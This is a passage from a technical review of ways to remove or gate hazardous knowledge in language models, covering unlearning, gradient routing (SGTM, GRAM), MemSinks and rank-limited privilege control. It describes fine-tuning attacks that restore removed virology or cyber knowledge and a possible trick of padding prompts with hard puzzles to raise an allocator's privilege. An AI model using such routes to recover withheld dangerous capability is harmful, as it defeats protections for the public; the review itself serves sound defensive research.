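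A likely explanation is that fine-tuning finds the smallest change that stops the model from giving an answer. Suppressing a whole category of answers takes a smaller change than erasing each fact, and a few hundred examples can undo the suppression. Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods seemed to remove these properly, with recovery below 35 per cent. Testing an unlearning method on planted facts may therefore make it look better than it is.

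Later work mostly supports this. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, a newer unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget data. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) studied why removal is so hard by making small models memorise either random strings or ordinary stories, then trying to delete the neurons responsible. Deleting them removed the random strings fairly cleanly, but with the stories it damaged the model's general language ability or left the stories partly in place. They also proved, for a simplified network, that ordinary training tends to store natural text in the same features it uses for language in general.

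More precise tools have not solved this yet. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) used two recent methods for splitting a network into parts to look for the parts behind particular facts. It could lower accuracy on film directors from 90 per cent to about 68 before damaging knowledge of neighbouring facts, and overall the targeted edits did no better than untargeted ones. Researchers also rarely know where a network stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) therefore trains invented personal data into known weights, using masks much like those in gradient routing, and checks whether unlearning methods change those weights. Given what happened with the invented birthdays, a method that scores well on planted data may not do as well on knowledge from pretraining.

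Some researchers hope to make unlearning last. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) finds the neurons that relearning would use and pushes their inputs into a range where the output is nearly flat. The gradient there is close to zero, so fine-tuning barely changes those neurons' weights. This may well slow a careless attacker. But Deeb and Roger broke an earlier defence against fine-tuning by trying many learning rates and training lengths, and any new defence needs to withstand the same search.

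In the best counterexample, which Rathi and Radford cite, a new model trained from scratch to imitate an unlearned one matched a model that had seen only harmless data. The new model copies the unlearned model's behaviour but not its weights, so it doesn't acquire the knowledge hidden in them. Wybitul's proposal for access control also relies on unlearning followed by training a new model to imitate the result.

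### Isolating single documents and facts

SGTM isolates a broad subject, so it suits know-how better than private records. Ghosal and colleagues wanted to isolate documents that a model memorises word for word because they appear many times in its training text. They first used masks like those of Cloud and colleagues to confine the repeated documents to certain neurons. This slowed the model's learning, and deleting those neurons did more damage the longer the model had trained.

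The damage comes from *co-adaptation*. The compartment runs while the core is learning, so it changes the errors the core learns from. In the toy layer, if the compartment neuron also supplies 1 on ordinary text, the core learns an answer that is too small by 1. SGTM counters this by switching the compartment off for text labelled as ordinary.

In the MemSinks design, every document trains the shared neurons, which make up 70 per cent of each MLP. The remaining neurons form a pool, and each document's identity number selects the same 30 per cent of that pool every time the document appears. Training on other text keeps overwriting a document's exact wording in the shared neurons, but the wording survives in the pool neurons selected for that document because few other documents use the same combination.

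In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, switching off the whole pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones, and the models kept the general benefit of repeated training on the stories. The method still worked when up to 10 per cent of the identity numbers were wrong. Deleting just one document may be harder, because there are far fewer neurons than documents and each neuron serves many of them. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could extract the text that remains.

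The same researchers isolated individual facts in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). According to Roland and colleagues, the method gives each fact a sparse mask and can isolate many facts, but it has been tried at only one model size. Unlike SGTM, it also lets sensitive text train the shared weights. Isolating facts is the right scale for a hospital that has to delete one patient's details, but the hospital would want to know how much the shared weights had learned about that patient.

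### What small models can show

The larger of the DeepSeek-V4 models has about 6,000 times as many weights as the Wikipedia model. Shilov and colleagues could not use the standard test of weapons-related biology, because models as small as theirs do too badly on it for the scores to be meaningful. They relied instead on loss, which averages over every word, so a model could in principle predict biology articles poorly and still correctly answer the one question that matters. They checked that the higher loss was spread over many biology words rather than concentrated in a few extreme ones, so the removal was at least broad.

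The experiments therefore provide good evidence that training can concentrate knowledge of a subject in a small part of a network, even with imperfect labels. They provide much less evidence about whether a frontier model with its compartment off would help someone working on a pathogen. As with filtering, a capable core might infer the missing steps, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could also supply them in the prompt. *K-Bench* (2026) raises a related concern about unlearning in general, which is that researchers often assume a fixed set of questions reveals whatever knowledge is left.

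### A deletion or a switch

As tested, SGTM is a one-time deletion. A company could turn it into access control by keeping the compartment's weights and using them only for approved users. A compartment set to zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so the execution guarantee would be easy to check.

Approved users, however, would not get much from the complete model. In the main Wikipedia configuration, it had a compute penalty of 85 per cent on biology even before any deletion, because one attention head and 64 neurons per layer were too few to learn the whole subject. Shilov and colleagues then tried a larger compartment of 256 neurons per layer and let biology text also train the token vectors and the MLPs' out-weights. The penalty for approved users fell to 30 per cent, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99 to 88 per cent. Whatever the core learns from biology text helps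 approved users but also remains available to everyone else.

For private records, neither configuration satisfies non-interference. Unlabelled records train the core directly. Even with perfect labels, the compartment still runs when the model trains on unlabelled ordinary text and influences what the core learns from that text, so different records would produce a slightly different core. An owner who needs a strict guarantee is better off with a separately trained expert.

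Cloud and colleagues cite Saltzer and Schroeder's principle and apply it to whole deployments. A company would remove the abilities each product does not need, then test the removal by trying to restore them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) follows this pattern in a mixture-of-experts model, moving hazardous knowledge into particular experts and cutting them out of the public version, while authorised users get the complete model. This is a coarse form of least privilege, with two levels of access for one group of knowledge. SGTM has the same limit. With a single compartment, a company that restricts both virology and cybersecurity would have to give a vetted virologist the hacking knowledge as well. Roland and colleagues' design has a compartment for each subject, but Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever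 will.

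## One removable module for each sensitive subject

In July 2026 Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the company AE Studio, published their design with a compartment for each subject, called *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM. The modules resemble the expert modules that Wybitul could describe only in theory, but they learn their subjects during the first training run, with no unlearning and reteaching afterwards.

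### Four switches, sixteen profiles

GRAM widens every MLP in a transformer. The ordinary MLP stays as part of the core, and beside it each sensitive subject gets a small MLP of its own, called a module. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the token's vector, E₁ is the core MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 for on or 0 for off. The core always runs, so m₁ is always 1. There is no learned router. The operator sets the switches, and they stay the same for every token.

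Suppose that in one layer the core MLP outputs (2, 1), the virology module outputs (1, 0) and the cybersecurity module outputs (0, 2). Three customers with access to different sets of modules would then get different sums from the same weights.

| Customer | Core | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp code | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) |
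| Vaccine laboratory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (3, 1) |
| Laboratory that also tests its own software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (3, 3) |

Each of the four modules can be switched on or off independently, so one training run covers all 2⁴ = 16 access profiles. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. Together, the four increased the number of weights the company has to store by about a quarter, though a request uses only the modules in its profile.

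A module can also be partly turned on. When Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, raising the number steadily improved predictions in that subject without changing predictions on ordinary text. It is hard to think of an access rule that would need a partial setting, since a half-strength virology module would probably make the model vaguer about all of virology, including the harmless parts.

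### Which text trains which weights

The core is everything outside the modules, including the attention layers and the token vectors. The model trains on *batches*, groups of passages that it learns from in one step, and the label on each batch determines which parts of the model run and which parts change.

| Text in the batch | What runs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Core, and with probability p_cr one module picked at random | Everything that runs |
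| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core with probability p_as |

In SGTM, text labelled sensitive never changes the core, and the compartment never runs on text labelled ordinary. GRAM relaxes both rules by an adjustable amount.

The setting p_as, or *auxiliary spread*, exists because sensitive text also contains useful general knowledge, which the core can't learn if it stays frozen. The setting p_cr, or *core robustness*, prepares the core to run alongside modules. If no module ever ran on ordinary text during training, switching one on later would disturb the model's answers to ordinary questions.

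Each module and the core also have their own *optimiser*, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Optimisers carry over momentum from earlier steps, so a single shared one might change the core's weights on a step that was supposed to leave them unchanged.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare every model with a *baseline*, an ordinary transformer trained on all the text. The *compute ratio* is how far through its own training the baseline was when it predicted a given kind of text equally well. To calculate it, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss after s steps,

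L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α

and read it backwards to find the step that matches the tested model's loss. They divide that step by the one that matches the baseline's final loss.

Suppose that A = 8, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, and that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 3.18 on virology. If a restricted model has a loss of 3.41, which the baseline reached at step 5,000, its compute ratio is 0.5. A loss of 4.01 would match the baseline at step 1,000, for a ratio of 0.1. A model with a lower loss than the baseline's final loss has a ratio above 1.

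The compute penalty in the SGTM experiments is one minus this ratio. It allows a fair comparison between subjects and between models of different sizes, but a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model has lost half its knowledge of virology. In the example, the loss rises by only 7 per cent when the ratio halves. Predicting a virology paper is largely a matter of predicting English prose, so even a model that has never seen such a paper will have a ratio above zero.

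### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million short stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four restricted topics each got a module: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Roland and colleagues trained a GRAM model of 26 million weights and five filtered models. One filtered model was trained on only the other 44 topics, and the remaining four were each trained on those 44 plus one restricted topic.

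GRAM scored 0.94 on ordinary stories (filtering scored 0.96), 0.95 on topics whose module was on (filtering, 0.96), and 0.77 on topics whose module was off (filtering, 0.78). Turning a module off also changed the stories the model wrote. Given an opening in which Samuel hears a strange whirring before dawn, the model continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny silver robots working in the fields when it was off.

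The averages cover quite different topics, as the scores on the project page show.

| Topic | GRAM, module on | GRAM, module off | Filtered model without the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Alien encounters | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Bygone eras | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Switching the module for bygone eras on or off has little effect. Presumably many of the other stories are also set in the past, and both the core and a filtered model learn about bygone eras from them.

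The stories also allowed a cheap test of the two settings. Roland and colleagues varied p_as while keeping p_cr at 0.5.

| | Ordinary stories | Topic on | Topic off | Topic off, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core never learns from restricted topics (p_as = 0) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Core always learns from them (p_as = 1) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The scores all rise together, so a company can serve approved users better only by accepting weaker removal for everyone else. The other setting, p_cr, works best at a middle value. With p_cr at 0, the model scored 0.98 on ordinary stories with every module off but only 0.87 with one on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, the core had come to rely on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79.

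*DEMix*, the older design with a separate expert for each domain, did badly here, scoring 0.25 on ordinary stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. It also scored low on removed topics, but only because it performed poorly overall. It has no core MLP that always runs, so each expert has to learn basic English from its own topic's text, and the small topics have very little. Roland and colleagues left it out of the later experiments.

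They also tried up to 20 modules, enough for about a million profiles, while keeping the total amount of restricted text the same. Results on ordinary stories stayed at around 0.88. Removing a module became slightly less effective as the number of modules grew, probably because each one had less text to learn from.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted subjects. Three were virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, each represented by a collection of papers. The fourth was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, which stood in for a company's private code.

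The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA adapters and the unlearning method MaxEnt. For the LoRA version, they trained a core on ordinary text alone, froze it, and added an adapter for each subject. They applied MaxEnt to the baseline model after it was trained. The scores are averages over five profiles: the core alone, and the core with each of the four subjects in turn.

| | Ordinary text | Subject on | Subject off | Subject off, after relearning |
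|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five training runs) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed knowledge of a subject as well as filtering did, using a fifth of the training compute. It also did better than filtering on the subjects it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to learning from all four subjects at once. Another likely reason is that GRAM's training sampled restricted text at three or four times its share of the data.

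The average of 0.54 for removed subjects is misleading because the scores varied widely. With only the virology module on, the model scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. It had lost almost all its ability on Lisp, but it could still predict cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did three-quarters of the way through its training. The averages imply a score of roughly 0.7 for virology when its own module is off. On the invented curve above, that would be a loss of 3.30 instead of 3.18.

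The reason is probably that Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so papers from the virology collection counted as virology, but web pages about viruses counted as ordinary text. They did remove Lisp from the rest of the code. The filtered models were trained on the same web pages, so the standard that GRAM meets is loose. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of all of Wikipedia, and the resulting model had a ratio of about 0.05 on biology. The two experiments differ in model size and much else, but a company that wanted virology to be scarce in the core would have to label the web pages as well.

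In a promotional newsletter, AE Studio describes the removed knowledge as "verifiably absent". That description is close to true for Lisp, but nobody has shown that it holds for virology.

The modules do seem to have held knowledge specific to their subjects. In three sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, switching off the matching module made the model worse mainly at technical words, such as "latency" in a sentence about herpes and "scission" in one about nuclear fission, and hardly affected the ordinary words around them.

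### Teaching the removed subjects back

For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each restricted model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. They went through the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result.

MaxEnt failed badly, with its score going from 0.46 back to 0.91 after half a million tokens. Before that, it had appeared to remove more than filtering did, though its scores varied a lot between runs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the unlearning methods it tested on cybersecurity knowledge also seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

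GRAM held up far better, though not quite as well as filtering. Relearning raised its score by 0.09, against 0.05 for both filtering and LoRA. This small difference is consistent with the core having kept a little restricted knowledge that fine-tuning could bring out.

The attack was also weak. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text against their filtered models. Their attack cost about $50, and at the same prices, all 200 passes over the text used here would cost about $2. Roland and colleagues say that the test represents a limited attacker and that a larger attack would recover more, even from filtered models. The result is enough to distinguish GRAM from MaxEnt, but it gives little idea of how well GRAM would resist an attacker with a few hundred dollars and a good collection of papers.

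### Where GRAM beats adapters

An earlier ICML abstract, written when GRAM was called GR-MoE, claimed that the method preserved abilities better than LoRA. In the final version the two are about equal, and Roland and colleagues call LoRA a strong competitor when its mix of training text is well chosen. The shape of the added parts made little difference in models of 100 million weights. GRAM behaved similarly with adapters or small MLPs as its modules, and adding small MLPs to a frozen core worked about as well as adding adapters.

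The methods separated when several subjects were on at once.

| | Ordinary text | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, virology module only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GRAM, all four modules | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, virology adapter only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, all four adapters | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Summing four adapters worsened performance even on ordinary text. GRAM's performance fell much less with all four modules running, although it had never run more than one at a time in training. Roland and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps the core learned to tolerate modules in general because it was repeatedly trained alongside random ones. They report results for the core alone, with each module separately, and with all four together, which leaves ten of the sixteen profiles untested.

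GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as ordinary text. GRAM ran and updated the core and all the modules on that half, relying on absorption to draw each subject towards its own module. With every module off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, against 0.85 for both alternatives.

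Part of this advantage disappeared under attack. After relearning, GRAM's score rose to 0.76, while filtering stayed at 0.85 and LoRA reached 0.86. Some of the knowledge that seemed confined to the modules was evidently also in the core, or close enough to it for brief fine-tuning to restore. The labels were also missing at random, as in the SGTM tests, which is the easier case.

### How frozen is the core?

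The main text of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes a complete barrier. When the model trains on virology text, "only the virology module is allowed to learn from that text", and the general-purpose weights are "temporarily frozen".

In their experiments, Roland and colleagues froze the general weights, or core, only some of the time, according to their technical post. In the 800-million-weight run, p_as was 0.5, so half of the restricted batches also trained the core. The run sampled virology papers at three times their share of the data, so these settings imply that the core trained on the equivalent of one and a half passes over those papers, compared with the baseline's single pass. Even so, switching off the virology module left a model remarkably similar to a filtered one. The module was running on all those batches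 and presumably supplied most of what the core would otherwise have learned.

As with SGTM, switching a module off gives a sound execution guarantee. But the model does not satisfy non-interference, because the virology papers helped train the core that every public user gets.

Setting p_as to 0 would not fix this on its own, because a randomly chosen module sometimes runs beside the core on ordinary batches. When it is the virology module, the virology papers still affect the core indirectly. The core would depend on ordinary text alone only if p_cr were also 0. GRAM would then satisfy the definition, provided the labels were correct and the restricted text did not affect how much ordinary text the model saw.

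Roland and colleagues varied one setting at a time, so they did not test both at zero. Their tests on stories suggest that approved users would notice the change, since the score on ordinary stories fell from 0.98 to 0.87 when a module was turned on in a model trained with p_cr at 0.

The LoRA version already has the stronger property, non-interference, because the researchers freeze its core before any adapter learns a restricted subject. It also performed as well as GRAM in the main test, so it would be the better choice for a publisher or hospital that needs non-interference. For dangerous know-how, a little influence on the core is tolerable if the removed ability stays hard to restore. In that case, GRAM's advantages with combinations and poor labels may matter more than non-interference.

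### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The last experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes. The amount of training text grew in step with the model, at about 20 tokens per weight, and restricted text remained at 1 per cent of the ordinary text. Virology stayed on throughout, so the scores for removed subjects are averages for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. (The project page wrongly describes virology as the removed subject.)

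| Weights | Filtering, subjects off | GRAM, subjects off | Filtering, after relearning | GRAM, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM and LoRA both followed filtering closely at every model size. As models grew, removal became more effective relative to the baseline, perhaps because a large baseline learns more subject-specific knowledge that a core trained on other text cannot pick up. But the baseline also improves with size, and Roland and colleagues note that after removal, larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A company worried about what a public user can get from its largest model would care about this absolute level of ability.

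The improvement in relearning is even harder to interpret, because the attack stayed the same size while the models grew. The attack used half a million tokens, which was over a fifth of each subject's training text for the smallest model but only about 0.2 per cent for the largest. Anthropic says that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive with scale. That may be true, but an attack that grew with the model would test it better.

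The results at the two largest sizes also come from one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM scored 1.51 on virology, far above its 1.02 at 2 billion. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined batches, which strengthened the modules' learning. They had been showing GRAM extra restricted text to make up for the weaker method and did not reduce it after the change. A check at 200 million weights supports their explanation, since the new method raised the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removal almost unchanged. Because of the change in batching, the largest run was trained differently from all the smaller GRAM runs, which makes the trend up to that size less certain.

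### Instruction tuning and open weights

As with SGTM, all these scores measure only how well a model predicts text. The models had also finished only the first stage of training. Before release, a company teaches a model to follow instructions and often trains it further with rewards, and nobody has tested whether GRAM's separation survives these later stages.

Instruction tuning may include advanced questions about viruses. If the virology module is off during tuning, the core must learn to answer them by itself, much as in a relearning test. If the module is on, the core may learn habits that work badly without it. The company could route these examples too, or leave them out for the public model, but either option would require good labels. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning among the open problems, along with the complexity that GRAM would add to a commercial training system.

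The closest follow-up so far is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, from October. It suggests that routing can be useful during reinforcement learning, but does not show how that training would affect modules that already contain virology knowledge.

GRAM could also make it safer to publish a model's weights, because the developer can delete the sensitive modules first. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weights models, chief executive Dario Amodei mentioned this research as a possibly promising way to make publication safer. Deleting a module prevents the easiest attack, switching it back on. Anyone with the weights can still fine-tune the core, however, and the experiments tried only a small attack of that kind.

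On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone argued in reply that it would, because an attacker would have to feed the model large amounts of virology, which takes more computing and gives the developer a chance to notice. The developer has that chance only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

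## Limiting how much of each weight matrix a request can use

GRAM has to be in place before a model's training begins. Rauba and colleagues propose a control that a developer can add after training, and it needs no labelled text or compartments. For each request, the operator sets how much of each weight matrix the model may use. The model keeps its full strength at the highest setting and is weaker at lower ones.

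### Privilege as reachable computation

The settings, written g, form an ordered scale of privilege, in the sense of reachable internal computation. Anything the model can reach at a low setting is also within reach at every higher one. The operator then chooses a setting g(x) for each request x so as to

minimise the average of g(x), while keeping the average score at or above u₀

where u₀ is the performance the operator requires, such as 90 per cent accuracy. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests need a setting of only 100 and the other 100 need 2,000. A single setting that serves everyone has to be 2,000, but choosing one for each request brings the average down to 290.

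Rauba and colleagues divide the work among three parts. The *monitor* collects signals about the request, the *allocator* turns those signals into a setting, and the *enforcer* applies the setting inside the forward pass. This monitor only observes, unlike the one in OpenSSH, which carries out privileged operations. The monitor and the allocator together act as the gate. Because the parts are separate, a company can replace a poor allocator without retraining the model.

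### A matrix at rank 1 and rank 2

The enforcer relies on a design called *Nested Least-Privilege Networks*. It replaces a weight matrix W with a product of two matrices, BA. A LoRA adapter uses the same kind of product but adds it to a frozen W, whereas here BA takes W's place. At setting g, the model uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

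where bᵢ is the i-th column of B and aᵢ is the i-th row of A. The setting g is therefore the largest rank the matrix can have.

The matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the product BA, where B has rows (2, 1) and (2, −1) and A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first column of B times the first row of A gives a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). The second column times the second row gives a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two matrices add up to W.

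| Input | Output at rank 2 | Output at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

At rank 1, the matrix responds only to the sum of the two input numbers and ignores their difference. No prompt can make it output (3, 1), because its two output numbers are always equal. So lowering g does make some computations impossible, but it affects every question that depends on the difference, whether the question is about virology or baking.

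The limit is also weaker for a whole network than for one matrix. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which still carries the original input, so a later layer may be able to recover the difference from it. Rauba and colleagues accept that reducing the rank in one layer may not remove an ability entirely.

The mechanism began as a way to save computation. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) used it to run one model with different amounts of computation. Halving the computation of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, lowered its score by five percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The two factors need less computation than the original matrix only at low ranks. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows, they need less below rank 1,024 and twice as much at full rank.

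Rauba and colleagues argue that limiting privilege differs from saving computation. They write that a model can still do everything it could before if it skips layers on easy questions, but not if it is held at a low rank. This is true of the individual matrices, but it doesn't show which useful or harmful tasks the weaker model has lost.

### Training at two ranks

The factors B and A initially come from a *singular value decomposition*, a standard way of splitting a matrix into terms sorted by size. The example above is such a split, with a first term twice as large as the second. Dropping the later terms from a finished language model ruins its predictions, because the model was trained only at full rank.

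The developer therefore trains the factors further. Each step runs the same text through the model twice, once at full rank and once at a lower rank picked at random. The combined loss is

e^(−s_full) L_full + s_full + e^(−s_g) L_g + s_g

where L is the prediction error at each rank and s is a number that the model learns for that rank. For a given error, the best value of s is the natural logarithm of L, which makes the weight e^(−s) equal to 1/L. An error of 4 then gets a weight of a quarter and an error of 2 gets a half, so the large errors at low ranks do not dominate the training.

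In an image-recognition test, Rauba and van der Schaar compared this approach with training at full rank alone. A version that gave both ranks equal weight raised average accuracy at the lower ranks from 48 to 79 per cent, while accuracy at full rank stayed at about 87 per cent. Rauba and colleagues later trained language models this way on about a billion tokens of general text. The models' perplexity stayed close to its full-rank level except at the lowest ranks.

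This training can help a company save computing, but it makes withholding a subject harder because it optimizes the low-rank model to predict all the text as well as possible. If the text includes biology, the restricted setting learns as much biology as its limited rank allows, whereas gradient routing would direct that learning away from the core.

### What low rank leaves in

Rauba and colleagues say they do not assume that any one rank matches any one ability. The training results give further reason to think of rank as an amount of computation. Rauba and van der Schaar found that the terms stay sorted by size, largest first. They also found that the weights in different layers closely resemble one another at low ranks and become more distinct as the rank rises. They interpret the similarity at low ranks as the layers sharing general-purpose functions.

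An older experiment suggests that specialised knowledge does not necessarily sit in the later, smaller terms or disappear first when they are cut. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reduced the rank of single matrices in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, without retraining it. The best cut to a single layer raised its accuracy on a set of facts from 13.3 to 24.1 per cent, and most of the gain came on facts that were rare in the training data. In many of those cases, the smaller terms had been pushing the model towards common words such as "the", and removing them uncovered the right answer.

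Sharma and colleagues searched for cuts that helped, and cuts to early layers usually did harm, so their result doesn't predict what a model trained at many ranks will do. But it is a counterexample to Rauba and colleagues' expectation that less privilege generally means a weaker model. Rauba and colleagues' definition orders privilege levels by what a matrix could compute if someone were free to choose the extra terms. In a trained model those terms are fixed, and adding them can make an answer worse. An operator who lowered the rank to hide rare, dangerous facts could therefore make some of them easier to retrieve.

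### Brackets, strings and five policies

The main experiments use three simple true-or-false tasks. The model judges whether a string of brackets matches up, whether one string is longer than another, or whether a string contains a given shorter one. Each task has ten levels of difficulty. The researchers trained three models on these tasks, including Pythia-1B, a smaller relative of the model above.

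Easy questions remained solvable at low rank, while accuracy on hard ones fell sharply. An allocator can therefore start at a low rank and raise it only when the model is uncertain. Rauba and colleagues measure uncertainty as one minus the probability of the model's most probable answer, so a model that gives "true" a 97 per cent chance has an uncertainty of 0.03. They compared five policies, and the table shows Pythia-1B's results on brackets, averaged over accuracy targets of 80, 90 and 95 per cent.

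| Policy | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 99% | 2,048 |
| Always the lowest rank | 87% | 128 |
| One fixed rank, chosen to meet the target | 91% | 469 |
| Raise the rank in steps while uncertain | 90% | 240 |
| Jump to full rank if uncertain | 90% | 315 |

Raising the rank in steps used about half as much rank as the fixed policy for nearly the same accuracy, but the model had to answer questions it was uncertain about several times. The jump policy needs at most two attempts. Judging by its average rank, about one request in ten went to full rank.

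The savings varied by task. On finding a shorter string, Pythia-1B scored 76 per cent at the lowest rank, and the step-by-step policy raised this to 89 per cent at an average rank of 291. On comparing lengths, it still scored 96 per cent at rank 128. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B scored between 96 and 98 per cent on all three tasks at rank 128, a sixteenth of its maximum.

That result is excellent for efficiency, but the lowest setting in these comparisons would have been almost useless for preventing the public from using Llama to match brackets. The models had just been trained on the tasks at low ranks as well as high ones, so it isn't surprising that they could do them at such a low rank.

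### Who gets the extra privilege

None of the five policies depends on who is asking. Suppose a company used the step-by-step policy on a model that knows some virology, and the low-rank model was uncertain only about hard questions.

| Request | Policy based on uncertainty | Policy based on credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public, birthday card | Low rank | Low rank |
| Member of the public, hard virology question | High rank | Low rank |
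| Vetted laboratory, hard virology question | High rank | High rank |

The policies conflict on the most important request. If lowering the rank has weakened the model's ability in virology, the model will probably be uncertain about a virology question, and the allocator will respond by raising the rank and restoring that ability. OpenSSH's monitor instead permits operations according to the stage of the login, regardless of how much the child process needs them.

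The objective has the same problem, because it minimises the average rank. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, answering it at rank 2,048 instead of 128 raises the average by less than 2. A security engineer would want a limit on what any unauthorised request can reach, even if the average were higher.

In Rauba and colleagues' framework, the allocator can take account of the user's role and the level of risk. They also mention a privilege ceiling for each request, and their examples of possible signals include a user's location and online behaviour. But in their experiments, they used only the prompt as the signal, s(x) = x.

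The person making the request also writes the prompt, so an allocator that grants access based on the prompt risks becoming a confused deputy, using its own authority for anyone who words a request well. Even without lying, an attacker might be able to raise the rank for the whole request by adding a difficult but harmless puzzle that makes the model uncertain, although Rauba and colleagues did not test this.

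A company could prevent the attack by basing the rank ceiling on the user's verified account and letting uncertainty adjust the rank only up to that ceiling. The enforcer would need no changes. However, a low ceiling on the whole model would make the model worse at hard questions in every subject, so a member of the public would also get poorer help with tax law. To withhold only virology, the company needs settings that affect some subjects more than others.

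### Suppressing chemistry

The mechanism can set a different rank for each matrix, and Rauba and colleagues used this to look for subject-specific controls. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and tested it on biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

The first experiments cut one MLP matrix at a time, to ranks between 716 and 44 out of 896. At moderate ranks, most cuts made no statistically significant difference to scores in any subject. A few lowered scores in particular subjects much more than in others, and the effects became more widespread as the rank fell. The largest and most persistent effects came from cutting the matrix that writes the MLP's result back to the residual stream. The strongest effects were often in the earlier layers in Qwen, but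 were spread more widely in Llama.

A search then looked for combinations of cuts that would suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology together. It started from single cuts that lowered the target by at least one percentage point on average and the other subjects by no more than one. It added up to nine cuts, keeping the eight best combinations at each step, and finally adjusted the ranks. The score for a combination was

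average accuracy on preserved subjects − 2 × average accuracy on suppressed subjects − penalties

with accuracies on a scale from 0 to 1. A preserved subject could lose one percentage point without penalty, and each further point cost 1. A three-point loss therefore cost 2, as much as the search could gain by driving the target from 100 per cent to zero.

The search found combinations of ranks that lowered performance on the chosen subjects while largely preserving it on the others. Rauba and colleagues call this "overwhelming evidence" that selective allocation is feasible. The result does answer the objection that lowering rank can only make a model worse at everything. Setting a separate rank for each matrix can target a subject, even though setting a single rank for the whole model cannot.

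The evidence is weaker for dangerous know-how because such a small model had little advanced knowledge to suppress. *SuperGPQA* (2025) tested the original Qwen2.5-0.5B on graduate-level questions. Most of them have about ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10 per cent.

| Subject | Qwen2.5-0.5B's score |
|---|---|
| Biology | 10.2% |
| Chemistry | 8.4% |
| Pathogen biology | 11.7% |

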